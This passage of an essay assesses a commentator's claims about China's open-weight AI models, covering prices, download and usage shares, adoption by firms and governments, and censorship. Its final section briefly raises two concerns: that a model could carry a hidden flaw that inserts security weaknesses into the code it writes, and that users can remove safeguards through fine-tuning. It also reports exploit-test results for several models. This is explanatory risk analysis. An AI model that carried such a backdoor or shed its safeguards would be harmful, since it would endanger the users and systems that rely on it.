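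Selective release therefore doesn't contradict Zhao's explanation, but it supports it only modestly, because the explanation fits both the closed models of the spring and the open ones of the summer. A stronger test would be to count how many of a lab's paying customers first used its free weights, but neither Alibaba nor the startups have reported such figures.

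## Adoption abroad, pressure on closed models and the spread of AI

Zhao told CNN that China's turn to open models "has dramatically reduced costs for developers and enterprises". The remarks Liu quotes include no figures. Prices from the second half of 2026 support Zhao's claim for routine work, but much less so for the most capable models.

### What the models cost to use

DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens when a new version came out on 31 July, according to Willison. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20 per million. A company that uses 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens a month would pay $19.40 for V4 Flash and $800 for Claude Opus 5.5, about 41 times as much.

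Claude is the stronger model, so part of that price difference reflects its higher quality. A fairer comparison is with GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model that scored one point above V4 Flash on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Shao and Graylin (2026) point out in *Has the AI race shifted* that V4 Flash still cost 60 percent less per task after OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80 percent. Cost per task accounts for some models generating far more tokens than others to do the same job.

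The saving is smaller among the strongest models. The company would pay $400 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the same for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

Running the model oneself saves money only at high volumes. If a server large enough for V4 Flash rents for $10 an hour, it costs about $7,300 a month, whether or not it is being used. The company would have to use about nine times as many tokens for the server to become cheaper than Claude, and about 376 times as many for it to become cheaper than DeepSeek's own API. Staff would add to the cost. Smaller models are much cheaper to run. Qwen3.8-27B fits on a well-equipped laptop and matched GPT-5.6 Luna on the Artificial Analysis index in August, though Willison found that it reasons for far too long by default.

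Not all of the saving comes from openness. Soon after Moonshot released K3's weights, seven hosts were selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, although competition between hosts should push prices down. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, gives other reasons for low Chinese prices: cheap electricity, efficient designs, and labs' willingness to give up profit for market share.

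### How widely people use Chinese models

Estimates of Chinese models' share range from 13 percent to more than 70 percent, largely because researchers count different things.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, counting at most one download of a model per user per day to limit the effect of automated programs. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers 15.8 percent. More than half of the downloads were of models uploaded by individuals and international online groups, many of whom repackage other developers' work. A compressed copy of Qwen uploaded by a hobbyist would not count as Chinese in this ranking. The study also covers image, speech and video models, where Qwen and DeepSeek are less prominent.

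In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads over the past year at 41 percent. That figure covers a later period, after many more Chinese companies had begun releasing models. Baidu, for example, went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. Hugging Face doesn't say whether it filtered the downloads in the same way, so we can't use the two percentages to measure how fast the Chinese share grew.

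In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked only about 1,500 prominent language models. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion of their roughly 2.04 billion downloads, or 56 percent, and American models had 723 million. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total, mostly because of its small models. Large American models did better when Lambert and Brand compared each model with others of similar size and age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had at least 17 times the downloads expected for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer than expected.

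Downloads also measure use poorly. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, even if nobody reads the model's answers, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers counts only once. Lambert and Brand still think downloads are informative, because the other usage data they found show the same trends.

OpenRouter's records come closer to measuring use, because they count the tokens that models process. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese open models' weekly share rose from as little as 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13 percent over the year. Lambert and Brand's figure for January 2026 is 72.7 percent, but it covers only the ten most-used open models.

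CNN presented the rise to nearly 30 percent as a rise in global usage, but OpenRouter's data covers only requests made through its own marketplace. It excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and those that run models on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use the data, partly because they thought it favoured models that developers couldn't easily get elsewhere.

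The latest figures are higher still. In one week of July 2026, Chinese models handled 57 percent of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, according to Gordon. The five most-used models there in mid-July were all Chinese. Tencent was one of the five developers, and its Hy3 model was free on OpenRouter until 21 July, so some of this traffic brought in no money. By August, Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads, according to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba’s AI strategy bears fruit with 3 billion downloads*.

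Scientists have also adopted Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers that used a single family of models. Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of the open-weight models in those papers, and Qwen alone made up nearly half.

### Companies and governments that build on them

Fortune (2026) reports that when Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, users discovered that it was built on Kimi K2.5, and a Cursor co-founder confirmed this only afterwards. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot then said that Cursor had trained K2.5 further and used it through Fireworks, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Usage figures would miss a case like this if the company didn't disclose the underlying model, since customers see only the name Composer.

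The investor Tunguz estimates that Cursor's Composer 2 came close to the best coding models at an eighth of the price. He suggests that Cursor chose a Chinese model because the leading American open models were eight months old on average, while the Chinese ones were seven weeks old.

Harvey's legal model, Tenet, fully completed about twice as many legal assignments as Kimi K3, the model it is based on, according to Xinhua's Korean-language service. In Harvey's tests in May, most general models fully completed fewer than 10 percent of such assignments, so even a doubled success rate may leave many unfinished.

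The publisher Thomson Reuters will use Thomson-1, a model it developed from Qwen, for document-review work that previously ran on Claude, a closed model, according to Fortune (2026). Joel Hron, the company's technology chief, said businesses could get useful results without ever-larger and more expensive models.

Governments have another reason to want the weights, because no foreign government can withdraw a model they already hold on their own computers. In June 2026, American officials briefly cut off some foreign users' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Singapore's national programme had by then chosen Qwen, and Malaysia announced in 2025 that its national AI system would run on DeepSeek, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). These decisions show that officials trust the models enough to build on them,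 but not how many Singaporeans or Malaysians use the resulting systems.

### Pressure on American labs

Kyle Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, argues that Chinese releases threaten the business of closed American labs. He estimates that Chinese models offer about 90 percent of American models' capabilities at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on fees to recover the huge sums they spend on data centres and training, so he thinks cheap alternatives undermine their plans. Zhao doesn't make this argument in his essay or his comments to CNN.

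Kimi K3 made this argument more convincing in July 2026. Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable. Many customers don't need the best model for summarising documents or answering routine questions. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, one investor said open models would eventually handle 95 percent of business queries. The crypto exchange Coinbase said it had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and Z.ai's GLM models.

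Chinese models could handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter while American labs took most of the money, because at July's prices, a million output tokens from Fable brought in as much revenue as 57 million from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-comparison site Arena, said in *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) that Chinese models still trailed the American leaders across their full range of abilities.

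American companies have responded partly by lowering prices. OpenAI's 80 percent cut came before DeepSeek released the new V4 Flash. Chinese competition may have contributed, but American labs also compete with one another and can pass on their own efficiency gains.

Other American companies have released their own open models. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published an open-weight model called Inkling in July, and Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to generate some of Inkling's early training data. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signed an open letter supporting open models, but Anthropic did not.

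The American government has also taken up labs' complaints about distillation, the training of a model on the output of a stronger one. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of using "covert" methods to build K3 with the help of Fable. Beijing calls such accusations groundless. Chan thinks distillation is a real problem, but that it can't fully explain how close K3 came to the leading American models.

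### Zhao's view of how AI spreads

Zhao is more interested in diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use. In his February essay, he writes that the United States has more capable models, while China "leads in widespread deployment". He gives three reasons. Chinese companies fine-tune open models while American businesses wait for better ones. Lighter compliance requirements in China let customers buy AI sooner. And Chinese suppliers more often sell a complete system, which encourages customers to build it into their daily work.

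Chan makes a similar argument in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, writing that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars and robots. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) adds that wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which then attract more users.

Open models alone can't explain why China would be ahead, because an American factory can download Qwen as easily as a Chinese one. The difference must come from how willing and able companies are to use what is available, so Zhao's other two reasons, compliance and complete systems, may matter more. American companies are also less patient than he suggests. DoorDash, for example, uses Kimi for what its technology chief calls "lower-level work".

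Zhao's main evidence is that 67 percent of Chinese industrial firms have deployed AI in production, compared with 34 percent of similar American firms. He doesn't name the survey behind these figures or define deployment, so a factory with one camera that spots faulty parts might count the same as one that uses AI throughout. The percentages also don't separate language models from older kinds of AI, so they can't show how much open-weight releases contributed. Zhao cites Deloitte as saying that many American manufacturers were still running pilots and would begin larger deployments only in 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

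Deepika Giri, who heads AI research at the market research firm IDC, told CNN that Chinese companies had excelled at putting AI into consumer apps and industry, even without the best models. Her view supports Zhao's, but she did not compare them with American companies.

Zhao's examples from logistics are weaker. He compares JD Logistics' 12-hour delivery in core Chinese cities with Amazon Prime's one to two days. But this sets JD's service in its best locations against Amazon's general service, and dense cities, nearby warehouses and plentiful couriers also make deliveries faster. He also writes that Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, halved cross-border delivery times by using AI to combine shipments, but he doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of combining the shipments. He doesn't say that either company used an open-weight model.

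The other half of his comparison, that Chinese models were about seven months behind, has a clearer origin. IEEE ComSoc's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) attributes the same figure to estimates compiled by Epoch AI, a research group. The figure is an average, and the gap narrowed briefly after DeepSeek's R1 before widening again. According to Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, K3 cut the gap to "a matter of weeks" in July. In October, Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro a score of 55, above GPT-6 Astra at 53 and below Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Zhao's estimate was reasonable in February, but the gap changes too quickly for one figure to stay accurate for long.

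### Trust, censorship and security

Neither Zhao's essay nor his quoted comments to CNN address whether foreign customers will trust Chinese models. Nathan Lambert argued in May 2025 that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models come from China. Willison (2025) discusses this view in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*. Some of these companies won't even run the models on their own computers.

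Running a model locally, or through an American host, keeps a customer's data away from the Chinese lab. Airbnb says it uses Chinese models only through approved American providers. But the model itself could still have a hidden flaw. Without seeing the training data, a customer can't be certain that the model won't insert a security weakness into the code it writes. Lambert's warning predates the decisions by Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which show that some companies in cautious industries now accept the risk. But companies that refuse rarely announce it, so the list of known adopters makes acceptance look more common than it is. Congress is investigating Airbnb's and Cursor's use of Chinese models, and this political pressure may discourage other companies.

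Censorship matters more for some uses than for others. A Chinese lab can filter answers on its own website and also train a model to avoid or slant certain subjects. Running the model locally avoids the filter but not the effects of the training. This may explain why models answered more candidly when run locally in a test described in Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley*, while Willison notes that Qwen 3 has built-in opinions about Taiwan's status.

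A programmer who uses a Chinese model to fix software may never encounter its bias, but a government that uses one to answer citizens' questions could spread that bias widely. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* describes cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which local adaptations of Chinese models censored human rights content or promoted narrower definitions of rights. Censorship has so far done little to slow adoption, as the title of ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* suggests.

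The security risk grows as open models approach the best closed ones. If criminals misuse a closed model, its owner can block their accounts or change the model. A lab that releases an open model can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

Anthropic tested how well several models could turn software flaws into working attacks, using 100 randomly chosen tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 percent of trials, compared with 6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills. The earlier GLM-5.2 never succeeded. The jump from zero is a reason for concern, even though Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in warning about open models.

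Z.ai has since become more cautious. When it launched GLM-5.4 in November, it held back the weights and promised to release them after "necessary safety hardening". Such work could make misuse harder, but the protections would have to survive retraining by anyone who has the weights. The hosts of ChinaTalk have asked whether Beijing has any way to identify a model as dangerous as Mythos before a lab publishes it. Zhao cites light compliance requirements as one reason AI spreads quickly in China, but he doesn't consider that they might also allow a lab to release a dangerous model.
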